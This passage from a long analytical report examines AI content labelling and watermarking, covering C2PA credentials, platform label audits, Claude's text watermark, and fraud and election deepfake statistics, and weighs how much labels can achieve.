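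People also remember "real" labels fairly well. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 204 people saw videos of President Biden labelled as either actual or deepfake. Participants later correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the actual videos, so a "real" label may fade from memory faster than a "fake" one.

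Proof of this kind is easiest to get for a professional photographer with a recent camera, an employer who supports the standard and no reason to hide. Unfortunately, many of the recordings that powerful people most want to deny come from somebody else:

- **Bystanders** use whatever phone is in their pocket. A person who films a police beating on a six-year-old phone probably can't sign the video, and can't go back and film it again.
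- **Anonymous witnesses** may own a suitable device but fear that the record will lead back to them. Whoever secretly recorded Ardol would have had good reason to leave no trace of the phone.
- **Archives** hold footage that predates the technology. No camera signed Romney's 2002 debate. A broadcaster could sign its copy today, but this would only show that the file hadn't changed since then.
- **People who receive a copy** may never see the credentials, because many apps strip metadata on upload. The person who filmed the event may have the signed original, but viewers can't always find that person.

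C2PA acknowledges that a change in version 2.0 of its standard may create barriers for smaller organisations that want to vouch for their own work. In earlier versions, a signing tool could sign on behalf of a person or organisation, and the tool didn't have to be on a trust list. Since version 2.0, only tools whose certificates trace back to C2PA's own list can produce trusted signatures. This presumably makes it easier to keep impostors out, but it favours news outlets that can afford to build an approved tool or are willing to use someone else's.

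Chesney and Citron foresaw people continuously recording their own lives so that they could disprove a fake, and warned that such an "alibi service" would be terrible for privacy. Signing individual photographs is far less intrusive, but it also puts the burden on innocent people to collect evidence in case someone accuses them of lying.

### When most genuine recordings have proof

Wider use of credentials would help people who have them, but it could hurt people who don't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point with its model. As more genuine recordings carry signatures, those without one come from a pool that contains a larger share of fakes. If a share $c$ of genuine recordings are signed and no fakes are, the doubt about an unsigned recording that passes the detector becomes

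$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)(1-c)}.$$

With the same detector as before and 5% of recordings fake, the results are as follows.

| Genuine recordings with a signature | Doubt about an unsigned recording |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 53% |

The side effect is small at 50% coverage, but at 99%, a reasonable viewer who knew nothing else would think an unsigned recording was more likely fake than genuine. That would make the police officer's denial far more believable, even though the bystander's video of the beating is genuine.

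*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the extra doubt as a penalty for not signing. That penalty seems fair for a government press office, which could easily sign its videos and should have to explain why it hasn't, but it is unfair to the bystander with the old phone. Viewers can partly correct for this if they know who made the recording and why it has no signature, but they often know neither. C2PA says that its warning against distrusting content without credentials may matter most once its standard is widely adopted. The warning is reasonable, but the table suggests that some extra suspicion would be a sound inference, so it will be hard to talk people out of being suspicious.

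Defenders can answer that credentials are useful even while most recordings lack them. A newspaper only needs to check the video it wants to publish, and it can ask the photographer for the original file, before any app has removed the credentials. If the politician in the video then calls it a deepfake, the paper can show its evidence. A court can likewise consider a signed recording alongside testimony about who held the camera and what happened to the file afterwards.

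A signed recording can also support unsigned ones. If twenty people film a police officer beating someone and only one phone signs its video, that video can confirm the officer's position, the crowd and the order of events in the other nineteen. Even without signatures, twenty videos from different angles that agree with each other are hard to fake convincingly. Journalists and human rights investigators have long compared footage this way and checked shadows, weather and landmarks. These methods are slower than checking a signature, but they work for footage from old phones and anonymous sources.

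People scrolling through a feed don't have the time or trained staff that newsrooms and courts have, so they usually depend on what others say about a video. A prompt correction can still help them. In one of their experiments on text, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's false denial with a statement that debunked it and confirmed the scandal, and the gain in support disappeared.

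## Audits of labels on platforms and in AI products

Researchers who test labels in experiments make sure that participants get a label. Platforms do not guarantee that AI content will have one, and since 2025 journalists and academics have been testing how often it does.

### Which image tools mark their pictures?

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) surveyed 50 widely used image generators. Nineteen of them (38%) put a machine-readable mark in their pictures, and nine (18%) put a visible one. The researchers asked each tool for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a tool refused to depict Trump, they asked instead for a picture of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two watermarks that had public detectors, and read each company's documentation for signs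 of others. They would have missed a watermark that had no public detector and that the company didn't mention.

The 18% figure counts nine tools, but five of them let users remove the visible mark, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, the survey's 2025 preprint, instead gives 8% in its abstract, which matches the four tools that offered no such option. Neither figure measures compliance, because the EU's duties did not yet apply and the duty to label a deepfake falls on whoever uses the tool.

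Eight of the ten companies that had built their own models marked their pictures. Of the other 40 tools, mostly apps and websites that run someone else's model, only 11 did, and five of those marked only some pictures. So a forger could often have got an unmarked picture by downloading a different app, without having to attack a watermark or run a model at home.

The big companies now seem to mark their AI output almost routinely. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026) found machine-readable marks in 15 of 17 files from ten popular tools. The other two files, both from Luma, had only a visible mark. But these tools were all well known, and most of the unmarked pictures in the earlier survey came from lesser-known ones.

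Visible marks may be getting rarer. In August 2026 Google said users could remove the visible watermark from its AI images, video and music, according to VC Cafe's *AI Watermarks and the Trust Layer*. Google kept the hidden watermark and the signed metadata, so viewers increasingly need a detector or a platform that reads these marks to find out where such a picture came from.

Public detectors for AI-generated content are still often missing or unreliable. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a census that the news site conducted with WITNESS after the Californian and European duties began in August 2026. Seven of the 13 companies they examined appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images made with the company's own generator. The EU had given older systems until December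 to comply, but California had given them no such extension.

Most of these detectors also read only their own company's marks. The European Broadcasting Union's guide (EBU, 2026) describes separate tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, and OpenAI's couldn't yet check video. Someone with a suspicious clip might have to try several websites and would still learn little if none of them found anything.

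Detectors can also miss AI images after ordinary handling such as cropping. EBU staff saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. In July 2026 Reuters made 40 pictures with Meta's image model, and Meta's detector recognised them all. When Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

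### Uploading marked files to see what happens

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to click to open the description to see it. The notice said "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One video can't establish a success rate, but the result was embarrassing for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which help steer C2PA and between them own several of the platforms.

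In a larger test that month, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved.

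In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files, each showing a person walking down a street, to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos. Of the 59 uploads, 36 (61%) had an automatic label.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
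| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two tests used different files, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Instagram's rise is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the choice of tools or from the device used for uploading, which affected the results in March. The platforms' mistakes are also hard to predict. In March YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, but in September it missed the only OpenAI video in the test. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files that carried them.

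Nobody had tampered with the marks on these files, so the platforms caused most of the failures and could fix them. In its guide to AI labels, Indicator concludes that platforms seem to accept low detection rates for other companies' AI content and leave disclosure to users.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, although the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools detect had generally survived. Someone who saves a fake from one platform and reposts it on another may therefore pass on less evidence than the first uploader did. Only TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own label to the file.

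### Fakes that people actually posted

A person who posts a fake may have stripped the marks first or used a tool that never added any, so upload tests probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive content. To see what platforms label in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts in late August 2026. They searched for 15 terms connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI, such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers judged whether 500 of the posts met the European Commission's definition of a deepfake.

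The 400 posts from the risk searches included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 48%. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, counting only those with visible view counts. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, and nobody knows how often platforms label those.

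Labels were much more common on AI content found through the AI searches. People who write "madewithai" under a picture have already disclosed that it is AI-made, so their followers are the least likely to need a label. These posters are also presumably more willing to add a label and less likely to remove a mark.

Creators themselves had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, but labels may reduce the attention their posts get. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes research in which people reacted less to labelled posts. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, thinks readers of an emotional post expect a real person behind it. People responded better to posts that AI had only helped to refine than to posts it had created.

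Platforms could settle many of these questions by publishing their own figures. The EU keeps a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labels on the four platforms they studied.

### Real photographs labelled as AI

These upload tests used only AI content, so they can't show how often platforms label real content as AI. But Meta's first label appeared on photographs with minor edits, and AI Directory's *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it* notes that Meta and YouTube have labelled some human-made posts as AI.

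The sample of 500 posts gives a very rough idea of how often posts without AI content are wrongly labeled. The researchers found no clear sign of generation or manipulation in 323 posts, and five of these had an AI label. If all five labels were wrong, the rate would be about 1.5%, but the platforms may have detected something the researchers couldn't see.

Even a low rate of false labels on real posts would matter, because most posts are real. If 10,000 of 100,000 posts were AI-made, and a platform labeled 60% of these and 1% of the real ones, it would apply 6,000 correct labels and 900 false ones, so about one label in eight would be wrong. A news photographer whose post was falsely labeled could lose a lot of credibility.

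Viewers are unlikely to spot the mistake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found no evidence that participants could reliably tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones by sight. The photographer therefore depends on the platform to correct the label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found three platforms, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube, that told users they couldn't remove such labels, and only one of the three offered an appeal. YouTube has since introduced an internal detection system and lets creators remove the labels this system adds, but not those based on more reliable signals. That seems sensible, although it also lets a deceiver remove a correct label added by the detection system.

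Meta responded to the photographers' complaints partly by making the label less prominent. In September 2024 it moved the "AI info" notice for edited pictures from beneath the user's name into a menu, according to a Verge report copied on techyes. Photographers no longer get a prominent label for removing a speck of dust, but the change can also hide the notice on a real photograph that someone edited with AI to put a bribe in a politician's hand.

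### Who notices a label?

In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, viewers could see all the labels on TikTok and X without clicking, but only 82% of those on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description. In an earlier audit, from June 2025, AI Forensics found that creators' own disclosures on TikTok were often buried in a long list of hashtags.

There is little evidence on how many people notice visible labels, since Meta's figures cover only displays and clicks. NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025) reports that in a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), only 19% of people said they saw AI labels on news stories daily, though most followed the news every day. Some of the others must have missed labels, but many probably read news that had none.

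### Working through the chain

These audits allow a rough estimate of how often someone who sees an AI picture on a large platform notices a label on it. The table multiplies the rates for four steps, first using favourable figures and then less favourable ones.

| Link | Favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks the file | 88% (15 of 17 files) | 38% (19 of 50 tools) |
| The platform labels the marked file | 65% | 65% |
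| Viewers can see the label without clicking | 83% | 83% |
| A viewer notices it | 50% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| All four | 24% | 4% |

The 65% comes from the September upload test, in which the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, not counting the two files without a machine-readable mark. This figure combines whether the mark survived, whether the platform detected it and whether the platform decided to show a label, because an outsider can't separate them. Using the overall rate of 61% would count the unmarked files twice. The 83% is the average share of labels that were visible on the four platforms, weighted by how many of the 34 labels each had applied. The shares of viewers who notice a label are guesses.

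The calculation also assumes that people use each tool equally often, spread their posts across platforms as the researchers did, and upload files without editing them. If everyone cropped their pictures first and only 45% of the marks survived, as in the Reuters test, the favourable result would fall from 24% to about 11%. Labels that creators add themselves would raise the result.

The 24% figure does not measure the share of harm that labels prevent, because an audit of ordinary AI content could hardly distinguish a system that catches every deceptive post from one that catches none. Suppose 5% of AI posts are deceptive and viewers notice a label on 25% of the honest ones. The overall figure is 23.75% if viewers never notice a label on a deceptive post and 28.75% if they always do.

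The share of harm that labels prevent is the share of deceptive posts on which viewers notice a label, multiplied by how much the label reduces a post's influence. If viewers noticed a label on 5% of deceptive posts, and each label halved the fake's influence, roughly as warnings did in the experiments on fake confessions, labels would prevent 2.5% of the harm. To estimate how many deceptive posts are labelled, the 33% labelling rate for deepfakes in the risk searches is a better starting point than the upload tests. But the EU's definition of a deepfake doesn't require malice, so the rate for deliberate deception could well be lower.

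### Claude's text watermark

Platforms can label pictures, but text often appears in essays, emails and reports that no platform checks. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would watermark text generated by its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU since 2 August mark all the text they generate, wherever people use them, including through other companies' products. Files that Claude creates also get signed metadata where the format allows it. Anthropic was still working on marks for older models.

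In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but was holding it back, partly because it feared stigmatising people who use AI to write in English as a second language. Both companies have since introduced text watermarks, OpenAI more narrowly than Anthropic. OpenAI's watermark is off by default, but developers who build on its models can turn it on, according to Vappingo.

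Anthropic says it has this policy because it has to comply with the law and because it thinks signals about where content comes from can give people useful context as AI content becomes commonplace.

#### What the mark records

Claude's watermark is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Vappingo. *A flag is not a verdict* (2026) points out that Anthropic's help pages say only that marked content "may have been processed by" Claude. If someone accepts Claude's rewording of a paragraph they drafted, that paragraph carries the same mark as one Claude wrote from scratch.

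Germani and Spitale give the example of a research group that uses a model to restructure an introduction and tighten the prose of a discussion. The researchers supplied the argument and evidence and checked every fact, but a detector can't show this. A watermark also doesn't weaken in proportion to the human work in a text. A detector may flag all of a lightly edited AI draft and miss one that somebody has thoroughly reworded, even if all of its ideas came from the model.

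Translation is an even harder case. If a Portuguese engineer writes a report and asks Claude to translate it into English, the ideas are hers but Claude chooses every English word. The AI Act exempts translations from marking, but Anthropic says its watermark will apply to all generated text. OpenAI was worried about people like this engineer.

#### Who can check, and what a negative result means

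According to a blog post by Papercheck (2026), nobody outside Anthropic could read the mark in late August. Anthropic has promised to help users and other third parties detect it, as the EU's Code requires. The Code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, and OpenAI initially limited its own to approved researchers and expert organisations.

The restriction makes it harder for teachers and employers to accuse people on weak evidence, but it also stops a student accused of cheating from testing her own essay. If her university has access and she doesn't, she should at least be able to see the result and have an independent expert repeat the test.

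As with pictures, a negative result means very little, since even text from an older Claude model may produce one. Southern (2026), in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, warns against reading it as proof of human writing. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI wrote an essay. If a tenth of AI essays come from watermarked Claude models and the detector recognises 80% of those, a negative result lowers the chance only to 48%. Claude's actual share of AI essays may be about a tenth. In a survey by the media research firm MIDiA in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 10% of consumers used Claude and 50% used ChatGPT.

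#### Why users objected

MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* argues that the watermark turned AI from a "hidden superpower" into a potential liability for most casual users. People who had quietly used Claude to polish a cover letter had to wonder whether an employer might check it. Some used Claude only because their company's software runs on it. A free tool for removing the watermark appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours.

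Some of this objection is a wish to keep taking credit for a machine's work, and readers have an interest in knowing about that. The engineer and the researchers have a stronger complaint, because they have done nothing deceptive but are more likely than a swindler to leave the mark in place.

Anthropic can fairly answer that the watermark is invisible and is not an accusation. It becomes unfair only when an institution treats it as proof of who wrote a text. A university could avoid this by asking a student how she used Claude before deciding whether she cheated.

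## Incident records on fraud, impersonation and elections

European and Californian lawmakers cited fraud and threats to elections as reasons for their labelling rules. Police, banks and researchers have counted cases of each, and their records give some idea of how often AI plays a part and whether anyone could have shown the victims a label.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most detailed official count. It covers complaints the public sent to the bureau's internet crime centre, which received just over a million in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints.

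| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and fake family emergencies | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Fake job applicants and other employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
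| Posing as government | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Fake emergencies, in which a caller may imitate a relative's voice, cost victims just over $5 million.

The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. This is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because investment scams cause large losses with or without AI, and they make up a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the relative gap is smaller, with average losses of roughly $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall.

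The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved. It infers this from the gap between the $632 million in investment scam losses reported as involving AI and the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall, but much of that gap could be fraud committed without AI. The AI count might also include scams that didn't use AI, such as one that merely advertised an "AI trading" program.

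Many victims also never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The AI estimate therefore seems to adjust for unreported scams, but not for reported scams in which the victim didn't notice the AI.

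British losses to impersonation fraud fell in 2025, whereas one would expect them to rise if cloned voices and faces were making it much more profitable. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts 2025 losses to "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as the boss, at £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Losses to people posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. These totals cover fraud with and without AI. The banks credit their own prevention work and customer education, so impersonation may have become more convincing while fraudulent payments became harder to complete.

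Losses to investment scams, by contrast, rose 40% to a record £221.5 million. The total includes some scams that began years earlier, because victims can take a long time to realise that an investment never existed.

### Inside a private call

A label had almost no chance of appearing in the deepfake video call that cost a Hong Kong company $25.6 million. The criminals chose the software, so they could avoid any tool that marks its output. The fakes appeared in a private meeting, so no social media platform could check them for a mark or attach a notice. The criminals also had a strong reason to ignore any law requiring people to disclose deepfakes, because disclosure would have ended the fraud.

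A fake family emergency adds time pressure. Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice and uses it to call his grandmother, crying that he has crashed a car and needs bail money within the hour. Even if the cloning tool watermarked the audio and the watermark survived the phone line, nothing in an ordinary call would check for it. She could record the call and upload it to a detector, but only if she already suspected a fake, and the story is designed to give her no time to become suspicious.

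She has a better chance if she hangs up and rings her grandson on his usual number. Her bank may also stop the payment. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to recognise customers who may be in the middle of a scam and to call the police. UK Finance reports that the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented losses of £58.8 million. Both defences work equally well against a criminal who imitates the grandson's voice without AI.

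Fraudsters can also use AI without making a deepfake. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's review of cybercrime, describes voice chatbots that screen potential victims in bulk and pass the promising ones to human operators. Criminals also use AI to write scripts for their call centres, and a human operator who reads one aloud leaves no watermark to detect.

UK Finance has data on where scams begin when victims authorise the payment themselves. The data come from a subset of cases and rely on what victims could remember.

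| Where the scam began | Share of cases | Share of losses | Where a label could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 66% | 32% | On adverts and public posts, rarely in private messages |
| By phone or text | 17% | 28% | Practically nowhere |
| By email | 1% | 7% | Only if the email service checked for marks |
| Elsewhere or unknown | 16% | 32% | Unclear |

Labelling every AI-made item online would therefore still miss at least a third of the losses. It would also do nothing about the many online scams that need no AI, such as an advert for a phone that the seller never sends.

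### Adverts on public platforms

Among types of fraud, labels and watermarks have the best chance of helping against scam adverts. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives to endorse fraudulent schemes. According to Europol, cryptocurrency investment fraud now happens largely on very large platforms, where criminals buy advertising to reach victims. A platform that sells an advert could check it for a watermark before anyone sees it, and also knows which account paid.

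The advert is also a good point to intervene because the victim doesn't trust anyone yet. Scammers usually then move the conversation to a messaging app, where the platform can't see it, and show the victim invented profits to encourage larger payments. British victims of investment scams made almost four payments each on average.

There is some evidence that better screening of adverts works. In a test by UK Finance and a major platform, shared intelligence about fraud raised the platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. The test did not measure the effect of AI labels.

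A visible label would probably be a poor use of a mark here. Many honest advertisers use AI, so "AI-generated" under a celebrity's face wouldn't tell viewers that the investment is fake. UK Finance also finds that people who trust the recipient tend to go ahead with a payment despite their bank's warnings. A platform could make better use of the mark by holding back any advert that combines AI video, a famous face and a promise of high returns until someone has checked it with the celebrity. If the advert is fraudulent, the platform should remove it rather than label it.

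Criminals can use tools that don't mark their output. Tech Policy Press describes another method, in which someone first posts a fake on an app such as Telegram, where copying and screenshots strip its metadata before it reaches the big platforms. A robust watermark may survive the copying and screenshots.

Platforms may also lack a strong reason to look for fraud. Banks can lose their licences for facilitating financial crime, and Europol notes that large technology companies face no comparable penalty over fraudulent advertising. UK Finance, which represents British banks, makes a similar complaint. Those banks have to reimburse many victims, so unlike Europol, they have a financial interest in getting platforms to share the cost.

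### Election deepfakes in 2024

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers every use of AI that WIRED recorded in elections worldwide in 2024. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. In another, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

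The other 39 cases were deceptive, though four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and had little to do with voting. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case.

Election misinformation often did not involve AI. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or with false captions, as AI fakes in its collection of misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. An AI label would not have helped in India when someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

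The cost estimates leave out that a forger with an AI tool can work faster and alone, without an actor who might later talk to a journalist. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part has always been getting people to see misinformation, not making it, and that AI doesn't make reaching people cheaper. They also think false political stories mostly reach people who already agree with the stories and don't demand high production values.

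Their evidence on how voters reacted is thinner. They know of no country where AI misinformation had anything like the feared effect in 2024, but a list of incidents doesn't measure the effect on votes. For example, the fake Biden call in New Hampshire could work only on people who believed the president himself was asking them to stay home, and nobody knows how many did. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Rules against such calls had existed for years and apply whether or not the caller uses AI.

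*Generative Propaganda* (2025) explains the shortage of hidden deepfakes differently. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. If that is right, the threat of punishment may partly explain why deceptive fakes were rare, and removing the rules could make them more common. It would also mean that much political AI content is openly synthetic, so viewers would learn nothing new from a label.

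These counts also depend heavily on where researchers look. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues gathered 231 deepfakes from social media around the US election, between May and December 2024, for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. WIRED recorded a third as many for the whole world, but it was collecting notable cases, not individual posts. Deepfake activity peaked before major election events. A fake that arrives just before a debate or vote leaves little time for a fact-check, which is an argument for automatic labels if platforms can apply them reliably.

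These figures are all from 2024, so they don't cover the elections of 2025 and 2026, when ordinary users could make far more realistic video.

### Did the threat ever arrive?

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argues that the European rules are "aimed at a threat that never really materialized" (Masnick, 2026). He published the article in August, soon after Anthropic explained its text watermark. Masnick says lawmakers feared that deepfakes would fool the public, and that marking AI output would make some sense if this had happened. But he says people have correctly identified most AI-altered content, and the most common problem is that people falsely blame deepfakes for their own misbehaviour, usually without success.

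Masnick also argues that the rules burden people who use AI responsibly, because many people are hostile to any use of AI and a watermark detector lets them accuse a writer who used AI only for editing. He accepts that deepfakes could still become a serious problem.

The 2024 election record mostly supports him, but the fraud figures don't. With $893 million in reported losses, it is hard to say the threat never arrived, even if some of those complaints involved chatbots and not deepfakes. Europol was already warning in March 2025 that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were enabling new forms of fraud and extortion (Fortune, 2025). Romero-Moreno goes further in *The enforced technical mandate*, arguing that deepfake fraud has outpaced the law.

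But the fraud figures give only weak support for labelling. Much of the money is lost through calls and private messages that labels can't reach, and the criminals don't intend to disclose anything. Masnick seems to be wrong that the threat never materialised, but he has a good case that marking everyone's output is a poor way to fight it. The main exception is adverts, where the useful step is for platforms to screen them.

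A defender of the rules can answer that serious harm could still occur even if the record so far shows little. Suppose observers had followed 50 elections and found none that a deepfake decided. If each election carried the same independent risk $p$ of being decided by a deepfake, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{50}$. This chance stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 5.8%, so the record would still be compatible with a risk of roughly one election in 17. The calculation also assumes that the observers would have recognised a decisive deepfake and that the technology did not change.

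AI-generated content has become more realistic since 2024, which probably matters more for fraud than for politics. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, whereas partisans often need only a crude one. Interpol reports that recorded fraud in Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025, and it expects AI and deepfake tools to drive a further escalation over the next three to five years (Irish Examiner, *Interpol*). Europol expects AI agents that carry out parts of a fraud by themselves to raise the threat to "unprecedented levels".

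Such forecasts deserve some caution. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar alarms about political misinformation in 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model, in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model, and in 2024, when AI image editing reached ordinary phones. None of the predicted waves of misinformation came. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of generative AI and elections, warns that too much alarm could itself reduce people's trust in democracy and draw attention away from other harms. Police forecasts about fraud have stronger support, because the losses are already large.

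### What incident records leave out

A fake enters a database only if somebody exposes it. The most successful deceptions are therefore the most likely to be missing, along with fakes in places that few journalists cover. A ban on AI deception could increase the number of recorded fakes at first, because marks would help investigators recognise fakes they used to miss.

Incident records can wrongly attribute content to AI or miss its use. WIRED's database listed a video as AI-generated when it starred a hired actor, and a fraud victim may not know whether a chatbot wrote the messages. Records also use different units. The FBI counts complaints, UK Finance counts accounts, and a single entry in an election database may be a picture that a hundred people saw or a call that reached thousands. Adding such entries together, or comparing one database with another, can easily mislead.

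The largest gap in incident records is harm that was prevented. They can't show how much fraud AI labels prevent, because someone who sees a label on an investment advert and scrolls past leaves no record. Banks can report that they stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in Britain in 2025 because blocked payments are recorded. A platform could learn more about the effect of labels by showing them on a random half of the AI adverts that pass its checks, then comparing how many viewers of the labelled and unlabelled adverts later report a scam.

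## The volume of synthetic content

Incident databases record deceptions, so they leave out harm caused by volume alone. Even if every synthetic song, article and video were harmless on its own and accurately labelled, people would still have limited time to listen, read and watch, and someone would still have to check submissions to journals and platforms.

### What labels can't do about quantity

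A hypothetical website has 900 human-made items and 100 AI-made ones, and each item gets one minute of attention a day. The number of AI-made items then grows tenfold, and a label halves the attention each one gets. If visitors have time to spare, AI-made items now get 500 minutes a day, five times as many as before, and human-made items still get 900.

Visitors usually don't have time to spare. If they spend only 1,000 minutes a day on the site, and an AI item with a label attracts a share $w$ of the attention that a human-made item does, human work gets

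$$1000 \times \frac{900}{900 + 1000w}$$

minutes. The table compares the results.

| | AI items | Human items |
|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 minutes | 900 minutes |
| After it, with labels and time to spare | 500 | 900 |
| After it, with labels and a fixed 1,000 minutes | 357 | 643 |
| After it, without labels and with a fixed 1,000 minutes | 526 | 474 |

The label helps a good deal, but human work still loses 29% of its audience. The label would have to cut attention per AI item by 90% to prevent the loss entirely. A listener who prefers an AI song is better off with it, so losing an audience isn't always an injustice, but the musicians still lose income.

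A larger volume of submissions also leaves reviewers short of time. If a team can check 100 submissions a day and AI raises the number it receives from 80 to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a day. An honest "AI-generated" label doesn't reduce the work unless the team rejects labelled submissions unread, which would penalise people for disclosing their use of AI. Software projects that invite bug reports have the same problem, because an engineer may need hours to rule out a false but plausible report.

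Susser and colleagues recount that arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that hadn't been reviewed, because moderating the many poor AI-written ones took more effort than the category was worth. As a result, people who write good surveys can't post them there before review either.

Quantity can also make one person's view look like many people's. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes 18 websites, on subjects such as recipes and homes, whose advertising income went to a single account. The sites had over 290,000 posts in total, and each credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-made portrait. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim and doubles the odds for each independent site that supports it. Three sites raise her confidence to 89%, but if one owner runs all three,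 it should be only 67%. Labels would show that AI wrote the articles, but not that the sites share an owner. Someone who runs hundreds of AI accounts on social media could also label every post and still make a fringe opinion look popular.

AI text on the web also ends up in the training data of later models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, in an extreme case, future models would write less like people and more like their predecessors. The paper measured the amount of AI text, not this effect. Watermarks could help a developer exclude its own models' output from training data, but it would need other companies' keys or detectors to exclude their models' output.

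### Music: half the uploads, little of the listening

The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The number has since grown ninefold.

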